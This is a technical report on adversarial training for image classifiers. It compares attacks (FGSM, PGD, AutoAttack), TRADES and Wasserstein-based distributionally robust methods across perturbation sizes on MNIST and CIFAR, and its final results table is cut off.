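# How loss choice in sample-based adversarial training affects robustness across perturbation sizes

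## Adversarial attacks, perturbation sizes and the losses used in training

Neural networks in general can be made to misclassify an image they would otherwise classify correctly by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool in this way. It alters each training image to increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered images with their original labels, whereas ordinary training uses a fixed set of labelled images.

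Each rule for altering the images has its own training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Some rules give hard images more weight, some change the pixels, and some change the pixels and add a controlled amount of randomness. A rule that protects a classifier against tiny changes may not protect it against large ones, so a comparison of losses has to cover a range of attack sizes. Most of the experiments use three standard image datasets: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32×32 pixels) and CIFAR-100 (the same format with 100 classes).

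### Adversarial examples and perturbation size

An adversarial example starts from an image x that a classifier correctly assigns to class y. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as another valid image that lies within a set distance of x and whose highest-scoring class is not y. The threat model is the set of images an attacker may choose from. This report uses r for the radius of that set, the perturbation size. Many papers use ε, which here denotes the weight on an entropy term.

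The distance is usually measured in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ size is r = 8/255, or about 0.031. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 of the brightness range. At r = 8/255, an attacker can shift each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight steps. Shifting every value by all eight steps gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Croce and Hein, however, test ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5, so a value of r is hard to interpret without its norm.

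On MNIST the usual ℓ∞ perturbation size is far larger, r = 0.3, because the digits are nearly black and white and people can often still read them. At r = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out. According to the same paper, most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at about r = 0.2.

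Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the near-linear behaviour of networks. Each change is too small to see, but their effects on the score add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by r in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by r·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, r = 8/255 gives an increase of about 96m, the same as raising one value of average weight by 96 times its full range.

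### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes a single step. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ. Backpropagation gives the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, and the attack moves every pixel by r in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, this step would raise it as much as any change of ℓ∞ size r could. The step also works on real networks. With r = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced an error rate of 89.4% in a network trained without adversarial training.

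Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within r of the original image. They compute the gradient there, move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of the sign, clip any pixel that has strayed more than r from its original value, and repeat:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

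Π denotes clipping, or projection. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains how PGD differs from plain iterative FGSM, which starts at the original image and takes T steps of length r/T. Those steps can't add up to more than r, so iterative FGSM needs no clipping. PGD needs clipping because it starts at a random point and its step size can be chosen freely.

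At the same r, PGD and FGSM search the same set of images, and PGD should do at least as much damage if it is run correctly. If PGD starts at the original image, takes a first step of length r and keeps the best point it finds, it reaches the FGSM image after one step and can only improve from there. A random start removes that guarantee for any one image, but PGD should still do at least as much damage over a whole test set, because the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide once the pixels have moved some way, and only PGD recomputes it.

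In the results of Mądry and colleagues, iterative PGD attacks lowered accuracy more than single-step FGSM, as expected. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at r = 8/255, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST at r = 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. When a paper reports lower accuracy under the single-step attack than under the iterative one, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats that as a sign that the iterative attack is probably faulty. One common cause is masked gradients, where the network's gradients give the attack no useful direction.

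The momentum iterative method (MIM, also MI-FGSM) changes how each step gets its direction. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total g of past gradients. At each iteration they shrink the old total by a decay factor μ, add the new gradient scaled to unit ℓ1 length, and step by the sign of the result:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), with α = r/T

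With μ = 0, this is iterative FGSM. Momentum steadies the direction and helps the search escape poor local maxima, but it helps most when the attacker cannot inspect the network. Dong and colleagues built attacks on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on both that network and another, Inception v4. Against Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and both iterative FGSM and MIM on 100%. Against Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2%, iterative FGSM on 22.8% and MIM on 48.8%. FGSM beat its iterative version on Inception v4, so the rule that PGD should match or beat FGSM holds only for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and gradients.

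In white-box tests, accuracy under MIM should therefore be close to accuracy under PGD. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, reported 57.95% accuracy under MIM and 56.61% under twenty-step PGD for one of their CIFAR-10 networks at r = 0.031. Results for FGSM, PGD and MIM in the same table provide less evidence than three independent tests would.

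PGD's results depend on a hand-picked step size and on the loss it maximizes. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to fix both weaknesses. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image.

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the standard classification loss. The step size starts at 2r. At preset checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
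- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. This loss divides the gap between the true class's score and the target's by the spread among the top scores.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD stops changing the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. This scaling doesn't affect the ratio loss, because the constant cancels. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy left an apparent accuracy of 79.67%, and switching to the ratio loss reduced it to 41.16%.

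An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. By this measure, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network at r = 8/255 fell only three percentage points, from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic defences, and 13 of them lost more than ten points.

### The accuracy curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack of size r. The accuracy curve plots this share against r, starting with clean accuracy at r = 0. The true curve can never rise, because a larger r allows every change that a smaller r allows. If a measured curve rises, the attack missed some adversarial examples at the larger r. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero, which also exposes attacks that stop lowering accuracy as r grows.

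Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy against perturbation size r for networks trained at one fixed size. At smaller sizes, accuracy was at least as high as at the training size. On MNIST, it dropped sharply soon after r = 0.3. Measuring accuracy only at r = 0.3 would not have shown this drop, and comparing two losses at a single r can mislead in the same way.

### From min-max training to worst-case distributions

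Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network as usual on the altered images. In practice, each training iteration runs a few PGD steps on every image in a batch, computes the loss at the altered images and updates θ by gradient descent on that loss. The update treats the altered images as fixed, which Danskin's theorem justifies, although its smoothness conditions do not strictly hold for these networks.

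Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, since the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the best possible gradient-based attack. Because this evidence is experimental, rare points with much higher loss may still exist.

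Robustness depends a good deal on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut the MNIST error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large r a network can overfit to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and show no robustness to PGD. Training with PGD avoids this but lowers clean accuracy. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training.

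The same problem has a second form, in which the attacker picks a whole distribution of data. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Let P be the training data seen as a distribution, with weight 1/n on each of n images, and let U(P) be a neighbourhood of distributions around it:

min over θ of max over Q in U(P) of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025) explain in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* that PGD training is a special case of training against a worst-case distribution. In this case, the attacker can move each image by up to r, but can't move it further or change its label. The worst-case distribution then shifts each image separately to the point within r where the loss is highest. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a limit on the average (squared) movement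 across the whole dataset. Under an average limit, the attacker can leave alone the images that the network already gets wrong and move those far from a decision boundary further.

Instead of fixing the neighbourhood, one can charge for departures from the data:

min over θ of max over Q of { E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ] − λ · D(Q, P) }

D measures the gap between two distributions, and λ is the weight of the penalty on that gap. The Q that solves the inner problem is the worst-case distribution. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses this formulation with a transport cost for D. It does not prescribe a radius, which makes the problem easier to solve but complicates later comparisons by perturbation size. Bai and colleagues note that a fixed λ corresponds to some budget, but not necessarily the intended one.

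Sample-based training represents the worst-case distribution with actual images, either drawn from that distribution or moved towards it, and trains the model on them. PGD training is the simplest instance, with one altered copy per image. The alternative is to rewrite the inner maximisation as an equivalent formula (its dual) and minimise that. Wang (2025) notes in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* that most earlier work on entropy-regularised DRO used the dual, which yields the worst-case distribution only indirectly. Wang's sampling algorithms produce the robust model and the worst-case distribution together.

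### Three measures of how far the data have moved

What the attacker may do to the data depends on D. An f-divergence compares probabilities point by point:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(dQ/dP) ]

Here dQ/dP is the ratio of the two probabilities at a point, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t·log t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if Q puts any weight where P has none. Since P has weight only on the training images, an attacker under a KL penalty can reweight those images but cannot alter them.

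Suppose the network's loss is 0.1 on training image A and 2.0 on training image B, and each image starts with weight 0.5. Under a KL penalty of weight 1, the worst-case weights are proportional to the exponential of the loss, e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 and e^2.0 ≈ 7.39, so they are about 0.13 and 0.87. The average loss rises from 1.05 to about 1.75, although the images are unchanged. With a penalty of weight 10, the weights would be 0.45 and 0.55, close to the original 0.5. Birrell and Ebrahimi show that, for a general f, the search over all reweightings reduces to a search over one number, so it adds little computation. Any protection that such a loss provides by itself against pixel attacks must come indirectly, from giving more weight to images with high loss.

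The Wasserstein distance prices movement instead:

W(P, Q) = min over π of E_π[ c(z, z′) ]

The minimum is over couplings π, which specify how much of the mass at each point z of P goes to each point z′ of Q, and c(z, z′) is the cost of moving one unit of mass from z to z′. Two distributions with no images in common can be close under this measure if their images are close. Shifting one training image by a single brightness step makes the KL divergence from the old dataset to the new one infinite, but the Wasserstein distance between them is tiny.

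Under a transport penalty, A and B both keep their weight of 0.5 and both move. If the cost is the squared ℓ2 distance, λ = 2, and the loss rises at a constant rate of 0.4 per unit of distance near A and 2 near B, each image moves until the penalty for going further would exceed the gain in loss. A therefore moves 0.1 and B moves 0.5, which raises their losses to 0.14 and 3.0. These distances depend on the slope of the loss and not on the starting losses of 0.1 and 2.0, which determine the weights under a KL penalty. An image that the network classifies confidently, but whose loss rises steeply nearby, would get little weight under a KL penalty but would move far under a transport penalty.

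(The "Wasserstein attacks" of Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, are a different idea: they move brightness from pixel to pixel within one image, whereas the distance here moves whole images through pixel space.)

The Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to the transport cost. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Control Based on Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives a definition with two reference distributions, μ and ν:

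W_ε(P, Q) = min over π of { E_π[ c(z, z′) ] + ε · KL(π ‖ μ⊗ν) }

The product μ⊗ν is the plan in which the destination of each piece of mass does not depend on where it came from. At ε = 0 only the transport cost remains. As ε grows, the penalty for departing from the structure of the reference increases, as *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) notes about ν. When the reference spreads its mass over all of pixel space, the penalty becomes too large for a plan that sends all of A to one sharp point. A and B still have weight 0.5 each, but each spreads into a cloud of altered copies. The clouds are densest where the loss is high and the distance is short, and they widen as ε grows.

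*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) argues that its smoother worst-case distribution is more reasonable to guard against, and less conservative, than the Wasserstein worst case. This may not help against FGSM or PGD, which find a single bad point for each input rather than a spread of points.

Some papers call W_ε the Sinkhorn discrepancy, and Birrell and Ebrahimi call it the Sinkhorn divergence. In this report, "Sinkhorn divergence" means a corrected version, W_ε(P, Q) − ½W_ε(P, P) − ½W_ε(Q, Q). This corrects for the entropy term, which generally makes W_ε(P, P) nonzero.

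### Penalties on outputs: TRADES

So far, D has measured the gap between two sets of data. The same kinds of measure can also be used in training to penalize the gap between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. This pushes the network to give similar outputs for both images, whereas a penalty on the data limits what the attacker can do during training. A paper that uses the term "KL loss" or "Sinkhorn loss" may mean either penalty.

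The standard example of an output penalty is TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues. They start by splitting the error under attack into two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within r of a decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities and L is the cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ, where λ is different from the transport penalty's λ. Other descriptions, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), use the KL divergence in the second term. This makes no difference to the attack, because the KL divergence and the cross-entropy differ only by a constant when f(x) is held fixed.

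Plain PGD training compares the model's output on the attacked image with the true label. The second term of TRADES compares that output with the output on the clean image and uses no label. At x′ = x, the difference between the two outputs is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so an inner attack that started there could not move. The algorithm therefore adds a little Gaussian noise to the image before its PGD steps.

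TRADES keeps the hard limit on the data, a ball of radius r around each image, but changes what the attacker maximises inside it. Birrell and Ebrahimi can therefore write it as a DRO problem whose loss depends on both the clean and the attacked image, as can Bai and colleagues.

The weight β trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.031 and tested it with twenty-step PGD at the same size:

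| β | Clean accuracy (r = 0) | Robust accuracy (r = 0.031) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On MNIST, at the easier perturbation size of r = 0.1, the same change in β lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by about four and a half points. With a larger CIFAR-10 network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered these figures to 53.08% and 44.04%, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

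On CIFAR-10, the network trained with β = 0.1 is almost ten points more accurate than the one trained with β = 5 at r = 0, but 24 points less accurate at r = 0.031. The two accuracy curves must therefore cross at some perturbation size in between, and the weaker penalty gives the better classifier only below that size.

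## Training with a Wasserstein penalty

In October 2017, a few months after Mądry and colleagues posted their work on PGD training, Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi of Stanford University posted *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. PGD training did well in experiments, but nobody could prove that its inner attack found the worst images. Formal verification offered proofs but required too much computation even for small networks. Sinha and colleagues wanted a method about as simple as PGD training, with proofs for small to moderate perturbations. Their method became known as WRM, for Wasserstein risk minimisation.

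### From a penalty on distributions to a penalty on each image

WRM starts from the penalised problem of the previous section, with a transport cost as the measure of distance. Take the cost of moving an image from x to x′ to be half the squared ℓ2 distance, and make it infinite if the label changes. (The earlier example of images A and B charged the full squared distance, so its λ = 2 would be λ = 4 here.) The attacker then looks for

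max over Q of { E_Q[L(θ, x, y)] − λ · W(Q, P) }

W is itself a minimum over couplings, the plans that say where each image's mass goes. Subtracting a minimum is the same as maximising over the plans as well, so the problem becomes

max over π of E_π[ L(θ, x′, y) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖² ]

The plan must start from the training data, but nothing ties the destination of one image to that of another. The best plan therefore sends each image to its own best point, and the search over distributions splits into one search per image:

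φ(θ; x, y) = max over x′ of { L(θ, x′, y) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖² }

Training minimises the average of φ over the data. At the maximum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty balance, which gives x′ = x + ∇L(θ, x′, y)/λ. If the loss is nearly linear around x, with gradient g, the image moves by g/λ and φ is about L + ‖g‖²/(2λ). To a first approximation, WRM is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on large loss gradients around the training images.

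The training loop has three steps:

1. Draw training images and start each search at the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Climb the penalised loss for a fixed number of steps (15 in the experiments): xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y) − λ(xₖ − x)).
3. Update θ by gradient descent on the ordinary loss at the final images, with their original labels.

WRM restrains the change to an image with a penalty, the second term in step 2, rather than the hard limit used in PGD training. The penalty rises more steeply the further the image moves from the original. Sinha and colleagues put the running time at 5 to 10 times that of ordinary training, about the same as for other adversarial methods.

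### Why the guarantee needs a large λ

The proofs depend on the shape of the function that step 2 maximizes, which is the loss minus the penalty. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance in pixel space, the loss can curve upwards by at most K, while subtracting the penalty adds a downward curvature of λ. If λ is larger than K, the function is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent approaches that peak at a steady rate. If λ is smaller than K, the function may have many peaks, and step 2 is a heuristic search like PGD.

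A large λ also keeps the images close to where they started. If the gradient is never longer than G, no image moves further than G/λ, which is less than G/K whenever the guarantee holds. Protecting against larger changes requires a lower λ, but the proof no longer applies when λ is below K.

The argument requires a finite K, which rules out ReLU networks, the most common kind. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its gradient jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation in a ReLU network is NP-hard, and they use a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit (ELU). On a toy problem with one class in a disc and the other in a ring around it, WRM learned an evenly rounded boundary with ELUs, but the boundary was still lopsided with ReLUs.

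When λ is greater than K, Danskin's theorem holds, so step 3 follows the gradient of φ, apart from the error left by 15 steps of ascent. Stochastic gradient descent then approaches a stationary point as fast as it does in ordinary training of a smooth non-convex model.

### The certificate

The penalty also gives an upper bound on the damage. Let r be the root-mean-square distance that a distribution Q has moved from P, so that its transport cost is r²/2. For any such Q, the penalised objective is at most the average of φ, and adding the penalty back gives

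E_Q[L] ≤ λr²/2 + E_P[φ]

This bound holds for every r and is tight at the distance the images moved in training. It also covers ordinary ℓ2 attacks of size r, because moving each image by at most r keeps the average distance within r.

Sinha and colleagues extend the bound from the training images to the population those images came from by adding an error term. The term shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, but grows with the network's complexity. They concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. The bound doesn't need this term when applied directly to a set of test images, but λ must still be large enough for the computer to find φ.

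The certificate bounds the average cross-entropy, not the number of mistakes. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that worst-case loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy only if the loss counts errors, up to a positive multiple and a constant for each label. With cross-entropy, the order can be reversed. For any r > 0, there are data and two classifiers such that one has perfect robust accuracy and the other gets nearly everything wrong, yet the first has the higher worst-case loss. Those classifiers are artificial, but the two rankings also disagreed for a pair of trained CIFAR-10 networks on the ordinary test set. A low certified loss is therefore weak evidence that the accuracy curve is high.

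### WRM on MNIST

Sinha and colleagues tested WRM on a small convolutional network with ELUs. They set the penalty per unit of squared distance to 0.04 times 9.21, the average ℓ2 norm of an MNIST image. In the notation used here, λ is about 0.74. The theory applied to 98% of the training images, because the inner problem was strongly concave for them.

"Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training" compares WRM with ordinary training and with training on FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD images. Those three training attacks used the ℓ2 norm, with the perturbation size r set to the root-mean-square distance that WRM had moved its images. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on clean images. The networks were then tested against FGSM, 15-step iterative FGSM and 15-step PGD, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The adversarially trained networks all made fewer errors than the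 ordinary one, and WRM made the fewest, even under ℓ∞ attacks, which it had not been trained on. The paper gives these results as error curves, without a table of rates.

Halving λ to about 0.37 caused more than 10% of the images to lose concavity and made the differences between the methods harder to see. In a further test, the other methods were trained in ℓ∞, with r matched to the average ℓ∞ size of WRM's changes. With the larger training budget, WRM was more accurate than the other methods on clean images and under small attacks in either norm, but less accurate under large attacks, especially in ℓ∞.

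The usual MNIST setting is ℓ∞ with r = 0.3. An attacker who shifts all 784 pixels by 0.3 makes a change of ℓ2 length 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, which is nearly the length of an average image and far larger than the small changes WRM's theory covers. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) tried WRM at this scale in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* and reported that it did not reach reasonable performance. They also cite a 2017 MNIST test by Staib and Jegelka in which WRM was less robust than training with PGD or iterative FGSM.

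### One budget per image or one for the dataset

PGD training lets each image move by at most r, which corresponds to a ball of radius r in the W∞ distance. This distance measures the farthest that any image in the dataset moves. The W2 distance measures the root-mean-square move, so a W2 ball of radius r sets one limit shared by all the images.

Suppose a test set has five images, whose distances to the nearest misclassified point are 0 (already wrong), 0.5r, 1.2r, 1.5r and 4r. If an attacker can move each image by at most r, they can flip only the second, and accuracy is 60%. If instead the mean squared move is limited to r², the squared moves may add up to 5r². Flipping the second, third and fourth images uses 0.25r² + 1.44r² + 2.25r² = 3.94r², and accuracy falls to 20%. Flipping the last image would take 16r², but an attacker who perturbs the distribution can move part of an image's weight,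 and the remaining 1.06r² is enough to move about 7% of the last image's weight.

At the same r, the average budget is always at least as strong a threat as the per-image limit, since it allows everything the limit allows. The two should also produce different accuracy curves. Training with a per-image limit doesn't reward the network for resisting changes larger than r, which fits the sharp drop in accuracy after r = 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues saw on MNIST. Training with an average budget includes some images that have moved further than r and others that have hardly moved, so accuracy should fall more gradually, staying higher beyond r but perhaps being lower at r itself.

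This prediction is hard to test with WRM, which fixes λ and lets the perturbation budget vary. To first order, WRM moves each image by g/λ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. As training flattens the loss, g shrinks, so the same λ produces smaller and smaller perturbations.

### Learning λ: the unified framework

Bui and colleagues fix r and let training find λ. They also widen the class of losses to include those, such as TRADES, that depend on both the clean and the attacked image. To do this, they treat each training point as a triple (x, x, y) and make it infinitely expensive to move anything but the first copy. The loss, written g, can then use both images:

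min over θ and λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E[ max over x′ of { g(x′, x, y) − λ·c(x′, x) } ] }

The choice of g determines whether the method is a version of PGD training, TRADES or MART. MART is related to TRADES but puts more weight on images the network classifies with little confidence. Bui and colleagues call these versions UDR-PGD, UDR-TRADES and UDR-MART.

The ordinary methods are special cases. If c is the plain distance up to r and infinite beyond it, no image can leave its ball of radius r. Inside the ball, λ(r − c) is never negative, so λ can only add to the objective and its best value is zero. This leaves the usual maximum over the ball.

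An infinite cost has no useful gradient, so beyond r the algorithm uses a finite cost that rises at 1/τ times the normal rate, where τ is small. Each attack step moves the image along the sign of the loss gradient and then pulls it back in proportion to λ, without clipping it to the ball. After each batch, λ falls if the average cost was below r and rises if it was above.

Bui and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at r = 0.3 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, then attacked both with 200-step PGD in ℓ∞ at the training size and above. Robust accuracy on MNIST, in per cent:

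| Training | r = 0.3 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.425 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.0 | 21.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| UDR-PGD | 94.3 | 90.1 | 22.3 | 3.8 |
| TRADES | 95.5 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| UDR-TRADES | 96.9 | 95.8 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

And on CIFAR-10:

| Training | r = 8/255 | r = 12/255 | r = 16/255 | r = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.0 | 23.7 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| UDR-PGD | 48.9 | 26.3 | 13.0 | 7.1 |
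| TRADES | 51.9 | 33.7 | 18.9 | 9.1 |
| UDR-TRADES | 53.6 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 10.9 |

On MNIST, the sharp drop occurs at a larger perturbation size, slightly larger for UDR-PGD and much larger for UDR-TRADES. On CIFAR-10, the whole curve rises by two or three points and keeps its shape. The results are similar on CIFAR-100, with training at r = 0.01. UDR-PGD gains 3.4 points at that size and 2.5 at r = 0.025, while UDR-TRADES gains less than one point at either size.

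The MNIST figures need some caution because PGD missed adversarial examples even at the training size, r = 0.3, where UDR-TRADES has 96.9% accuracy under PGD but 92.2% under AutoAttack. Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack only at that size, where UDR-TRADES beat plain TRADES by 1.3 points, so the 88.5% at r = 0.425 was not checked with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the gains under AutoAttack are also small. Using a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and the full test set, UDR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.12% to 52.98% for PGD training and from 53.82% to 54.45% for TRADES, while clean accuracy fell by 0.3 and 0.8 points, respectively.

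It's also unclear that the average budget produced the gains. By the end of UDR-PGD training on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ change was 0.034, compared with 0.031 for PGD, and no pixel had moved by more than 1.1 times r. An average that close to the maximum means nearly every image had moved the same distance, so the network was in effect training on a slightly larger ball, with little trading of budget between images. But the larger ball alone doesn't explain the result, because PGD training with a fixed r of 0.034 reached 46.7% at 8/255, against 48.9% for UDR-PGD. Bui and colleagues credit the soft wall, which lets the search reach higher peaks of the loss. In their two-dimensional toy experiment, λ went to zero from every starting value. Once λ is zero, only the number and size of the attack steps limit the movement.

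### Attacking with an average budget

Until 2023, papers that trained against distributional threats still tested their networks with per-image attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, built an attack that spends an average budget. It rests on sensitivity analysis, which asks how fast the worst-case loss grows as r increases from zero. For ℓ∞ changes under a W2 budget the answer is

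V(r) = V(0) + r·Υ + o(r), with Υ = ( E[ ‖∇ₓL‖₁² ] )^(1/2)

Here V(r) is the worst-case expected loss. To see where Υ comes from, note that moving an image by a small ℓ∞ distance d raises its loss by at most d times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient. The best way to share out a fixed sum of squared distances is in proportion to those norms, so each image moves in the FGSM direction by

d = r · ‖∇ₓL‖₁ / Υ

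If two images have gradient norms 1 and 3, then Υ = √5 ≈ 2.24, and the images move 0.45r and 1.34r. This raises the average loss by 2.24r, compared with 2r if both images move by r. The iterated version, W-PGD, repeats small steps of this kind and rescales the changes whenever they exceed the budget. With a W∞ budget instead of a W2 budget, W-PGD becomes ordinary PGD.

Cross-entropy works poorly for such an attack because its gradient is often large on images that the network already misclassifies, and perturbing them wastes the budget. Bai and colleagues therefore took the difference of logits ratio from AutoAttack, set it to zero for misclassified images, and called the new loss ReDLR. They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, using networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. AutoAttack, which limits the perturbation of each image separately, left 57.66%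 accuracy on average. W-PGD left 61.32% with cross-entropy, 79.00% with the unmodified ratio and 45.46% with ReDLR, so it exploited the stronger threat model only with ReDLR. WRM's inner search also maximizes cross-entropy, so much of its perturbation may well go to images that the network already misclassifies, although the network can still learn from those images during training.

Robustness to one threat does not guarantee robustness to the other. Two of the networks that Bai and colleagues tested, which RobustBench lists as Chen2020Adversarial and Andriushchenko2020Understanding, change places when the threat changes (accuracy in per cent):

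| r | Chen, per-image limit | Andriushchenko, per-image limit | Chen, average budget | Andriushchenko, average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 86.04 | 79.85 | 86.04 | 79.85 |
| 2/255 | 79.68 | 72.30 | 67.45 | 66.16 |
| 4/255 | 71.61 | 64.45 | 51.23 | 55.83 |
| 8/255 | 51.56 | 43.93 | 29.66 | 37.86 |

When the perturbation limit applies to each image, the Chen network is ahead at every perturbation size. When the limit applies to the average across images, it is slightly ahead at 2/255 but eight points behind at 8/255.

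Even W-PGD with ReDLR greatly overestimates a network's robustness. Le and colleagues noticed that it sends each image's full weight to a single point, often well past the decision boundary, where the extra distance doesn't help the attack. They collected several candidate points per image, pulled each back towards the original until it just crossed the boundary, and solved a linear programme for the best use of the budget, as in the five-image example. For one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at r = 8/255, this cut the accuracy under a W2 budget from 46.71% to 31.42%. A new search, which moves towards the strongest rival classes until the predicted label changes, cut it to 25.19%. The same network had 55.54% accuracy under AutoAttack with a per-image limit. The new search gave the lowest W2 accuracy on all 18 networks they tested.

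### TRADES with an average budget

The 2023 paper proposed two training methods but did not test them. Bai and colleagues (2025) used the same analysis to extend TRADES, keeping its two terms but replacing the per-image ball in the second with a W2 ball. They generate the altered images using W-PGD with ReDLR, then train the network on them with cross-entropy, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient there.

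An average budget is awkward to apply in batches because the perturbation allowed for one image depends on all the others, and Υ changes with every update of the network. Bai and colleagues estimate Υ from a random 10% of the training set before each update. They give the batch a budget of r·Υ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is the value for the batch alone, so batches with steeper gradients get larger budgets. They then run 20 W-PGD steps within that budget.

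They used the method to fine-tune five RobustBench networks at r = 8/255, with β = 6, for up to 20 epochs on 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 training images. The remaining 10,000 served to choose the best epoch. They first disturbed each network slightly, either by resetting its last layer and training only that or by adding a little noise to all the weights and training everything. The best result for each network, before → after fine-tuning, in per cent:

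| Network (extra pre-training data) | Clean | Per-image limit | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019 (none) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
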